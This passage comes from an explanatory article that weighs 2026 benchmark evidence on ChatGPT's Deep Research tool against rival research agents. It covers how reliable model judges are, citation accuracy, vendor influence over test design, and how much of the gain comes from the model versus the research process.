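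The medical and legal results are more informative than those of a general benchmark because specialists set the standard. But a model graded the reports, and the 100 tasks cover ten fields, so each field has only ten on average. The o3 tool's lead over Gemini in medicine could easily come from a few questions. Perplexity gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the o3 tool's overall score, but this measures how much the score varied when the same judge graded the same reports again, not how much it would vary with different questions or a second run of the tool.

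It is hard to say how much Perplexity's product benefited from the company writing the test. The company chose requests whose users had shown dissatisfaction, and it sent a checklist back for revision whenever its own tool scored above 90%. Both steps should have made the test harder for its product. But it also rewrote the questions to include the kinds of detail that lead to good results on Perplexity, and it compared its full consumer product with developer versions of its rivals.

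### A comparison that spans the update

OpenAI promised "more accurate, credible reports" than the old tool produced. The most direct test would give both versions the same questions and the same judge. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, comes close to this. In September 2026, Meituan published scores for its own research agent and three rivals, including ChatGPT's Deep Research with GPT-5.6 Sol selected, and set them beside the existing leaderboards.

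One of the benchmarks was DeepResearch Bench II, which has 132 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Its 9,430 criteria are drawn from investigative articles by experts and took more than 400 hours of expert review. A report passes a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference. For example, on a question about managing investment portfolios, Meituan's own agent lost points for omitting two required items, Treynor and CPPI. The leaderboard already had a score for the o3 version, and the judge was GPT-5.5 in both cases.

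| DeepResearch Bench II (%) | o3 version | With GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the required information | 38.05 | 41.97 | +3.92 |
| Analysis | 46.37 | 52.26 | +5.89 |
| Presentation | 83.49 | 86.98 | +3.49 |
| Overall | 43.00 | 47.16 | +4.16 |

Each task had an average of 71 criteria, so a gain of 4.16 points means that the newer version met about three more per task, though it still missed more than half of the criteria. On the original DeepResearch Bench, a score of 50 means that a report is as good as one by Google's tool from April 2025. The newer version scored 54.95, compared with 47.84 for the leaderboard's OpenAI entry, which is apparently also from 2025.

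Deep Research probably produced fuller and better-argued reports in September 2026 than in 2025, because the scores rose on every part of both tests and Meituan has little to gain from making one version of OpenAI's product look better than another. The size of the gain is less certain. The leaderboard and Meituan generated their reports at different times, when the web held different pages, and Meituan averaged only the reports that had completed grades. GPT-5.5 might also score the writing of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closely related model, higher than that of the older o3.

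The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the February update either. Meituan's testers selected GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the one OpenAI introduced in February, so some or all of the gain could have come after the update. Meituan also didn't run the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, so its figures don't measure whether the newer reports supported their claims better.

### Why the controls can't take the credit

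Under Meituan's protocol, testers entered only the original question and collected the report, so nobody chose trusted websites or rewrote the plan to suit the task. The gain in the table must therefore come from something other than the user's choices, such as the model or the way OpenAI's software organises the research.

*DRACO* has the same limitation, since it tested single requests with no follow-up. A test of the controls would need people to use them, and the result would depend on who those people were. An accountant who knows which regulator publishes the figures would probably make a better site list than a student, and a bad list could lower the score.

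Even a comparison with legacy mode, while it lasted, could not have separated the new model from any other changes to the research process. Meituan's experiments with its own agent show how much this matters. The company first gave an older model a simple process of searching and then writing. It then put the same model into a more elaborate process, in which several planners draft an outline, separate researchers write the sections and editors revise them. Finally, it replaced the model:

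| Score | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, simple process | 47.65 | 33.13 | 60.33 |
| Older model, elaborate process | 53.58 | 48.68 | 71.90 |
| Newer model, elaborate process | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

On DeepResearch Bench II, the elaborate process added 15.55 points and the newer model 2.67. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might well have credited the newer model with the whole improvement. Outsiders are in that position with Deep Research. They know that OpenAI changed the model and added a planning step on the same day, and they don't know what else it changed. (The order also matters. The newer model might have added more if Meituan had tried it with the simple process first.)

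### ChatGPT and its rivals in autumn 2026

The most recent results come from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026). *CompareDR* tested nine systems, including ChatGPT's Deep Research with GPT-6, on 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, its successor and ResearchRubrics.

The judge, GPT-5.5, rated each report from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether a spending estimate states its assumptions. Human reviewers had approved all 1,099 criteria in advance. GPT-5.5 also compared reports in pairs, once in each order, because model judges sometimes favour the report they read first. For claims that could affect the result, a second model opened the cited pages and, if necessary, searched for other evidence.

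| Score out of 100 | Evidence | Responsiveness | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86.09 | 93.07 | 72.35 | 83.08 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.60 | 93.59 | 66.61 | 82.62 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.55 | 90.88 | 74.52 | 78.86 |
| Claude Research (Opus 5) | 69.58 | 86.74 | 45.33 | 66.93 |
| Gemini Deep Research (3.7 Flash) | 46.11 | 81.25 | 33.42 | 51.22 |

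(The overall score also includes reasoning and synthesis, in which LongCat was ahead of ChatGPT.)

ChatGPT's first place is good news for its users, especially because several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes the second-place system, LongCat. ChatGPT's lead over LongCat is less than half a point, which is too small to matter. Gemini scored low partly because the researchers tested 3.7 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line.

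The evidence score looks like the best available measure of "credible", but it combines ratings of source quality with ratings of how well the sources back the report, so it is not the percentage of claims that are supported. It also depends partly on how the other eight systems did. The second model checked only selected claims, so a report could score 86 even if some of its less important claims had wrong citations.

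Wu and colleagues tested the judge by having a team member read 80 pairs of anonymous reports and say which was better. The judge agreed with the team member on 69 pairs (86%) overall, but on only 59% when the question was which report had better evidence. Random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would match about a third of the time, so the judge is better than chance, but it is weakest on the question most relevant to OpenAI's promise.

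The judge also matched 69 of the human reviewer's overall choices whether or not it had the findings from the source checks. The reviewer, who received the question, the two reports and a set of definitions, may have preferred reports for qualities visible on the page. If so, overall human preference may be a poor standard for accuracy.

### Whether the citations hold up

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older Deep Research tool scored 78% on the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, compared with 94% for Claude with search. At that rate, a random sample of ten claims would have about a 92% chance of including at least one unsupported claim. The rate for the current tool may be quite different.

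That check begins once the page has loaded, while the paper is mainly about citations whose web addresses don't exist. Testers should report dead links separately from live pages that don't contain the claim.

Newer models do not necessarily cite better. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) gives results by model, so they don't apply directly to ChatGPT's Deep Research:

| | Share of factual checks passed | Share of tasks completed |
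|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 39–59% | 100% |
| Google Gemini models | 45–49% | not given here |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 83–97% (Anthropic models) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 83–97% (Anthropic models) |

The OpenAI models gave the most citations, with 1,272 from GPT-5 Mini alone. The researchers suggest that a model that merges more passages has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic's models also failed to complete some tasks. If those were the hard tasks, leaving them out would have raised the models' measured accuracy. The results are still a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of quality.

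In Meituan's results for ResearchRubrics, the September version of ChatGPT's tool met 64.43% of the weighted criteria for citation quality, close to Claude's 67.27% and about twice Gemini's 32.71%. It scored 83.57% on the requirements stated in the request. The tool is apparently better at covering what the user asked for than at supporting it with citations, though the two sets of criteria may not be equally hard.

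*DeepFact* (2026) classifies the errors in such reports, including several types that a reader would miss in a quick look at the source. A report may describe a real finding but credit it to the wrong authors or year. It may omit a condition and present a result for one group as a general rule, or cite two studies with opposite results as if they agreed. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence for a claim about law is a system's accuracy on biomedical questions. The IT manager would have the same problem if a report cited a survey of hospitals for the claim that most companies use a certain password manager.

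These errors resemble the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found in reports from two newer models. Missing information is at least as common. In Meituan's test, every system, including the company's own, left out more than half of the information in the experts' articles. Checking citations can't reveal an omission, so a reader who knows little about the subject could ask the tool what evidence would change its conclusion.

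### How far to trust the judges

A model judge can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *DeepFact* gives an example in which a report listed three "multi-hop" question sets, whose questions take several steps to answer, on which an agent called DeepResearcher had been tested. The judge confirmed that the cited paper used all three sets, but overlooked the "multi-hop" description and marked the sentence as supported. A human marked it as contradicted by the source because one of the three, Natural Questions, is not a multi-hop set.

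Wu and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 40 reports. A model wrote a better version, a worse version and a different but equally good version of each, and people confirmed the results. The framework, this time with a DeepSeek model as judge, detected 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 deteriorations. When the change concerned evidence, it was right in 8 of 18 cases. A judge that detects fewer than half of deliberate deteriorations could easily miss a version of Deep Research that had become slightly worse.

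The choice of judge can also change a score by more than any improvement in the tool. *DRACO* gives results from three judges for the same reports:

| Judge | OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 58.7% |

The o3 tool's score fell by 20 points when GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, although the reports were the same. The top four systems kept the same order whichever model judged. The paper describes the order of the systems as stable, but OpenAI's tool beat Opus 4.5 with one judge, tied with another and lost clearly with the third. The third judge was also a Claude model, which may have biased it towards Opus 4.5. *DREAM* also found that rankings changed little when the judge changed, so the choice of judge seems to affect rankings most when systems have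 similar scores.

Companies may choose the judge that suits them. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of later *DRACO* results, warns that companies reported the scores themselves and that the leading entries are Anthropic models graded by an Anthropic judge. A company that makes a research tool can also shape the test questions or choose the settings for its rivals' tools. When a company reports that its own tool leads by a few points, the difference deserves little weight, though none of this proves that the result is wrong.

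Products also change faster than researchers can test them. *DRBench Pro* (2026) appeared in November but includes the o3 version of Deep Research, which OpenAI had replaced in ChatGPT nine months earlier. The paper cautions that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for different settings, versions and measures. The choice of reports can also change the results considerably. In Wu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT led LongCat by less than half a point in one set of reports (83.08 to 82.62) and by more than 15 points in a second set (84.12 to 68.77), which covered seven of the nine systems.

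### How current models do on real research work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used human graders instead of model judges. They tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held the models to the standard they expect of colleagues. In October, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

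*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work in November. None met the standard the research group expects of its staff, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch didn't test Deep Research, and its tasks include many that no one would give a report-writing tool. But research also calls for judgement that a citation check doesn't measure. Even if a report's citations were perfect, the IT manager would still have to work out which of its 40 claims should decide the purchase.
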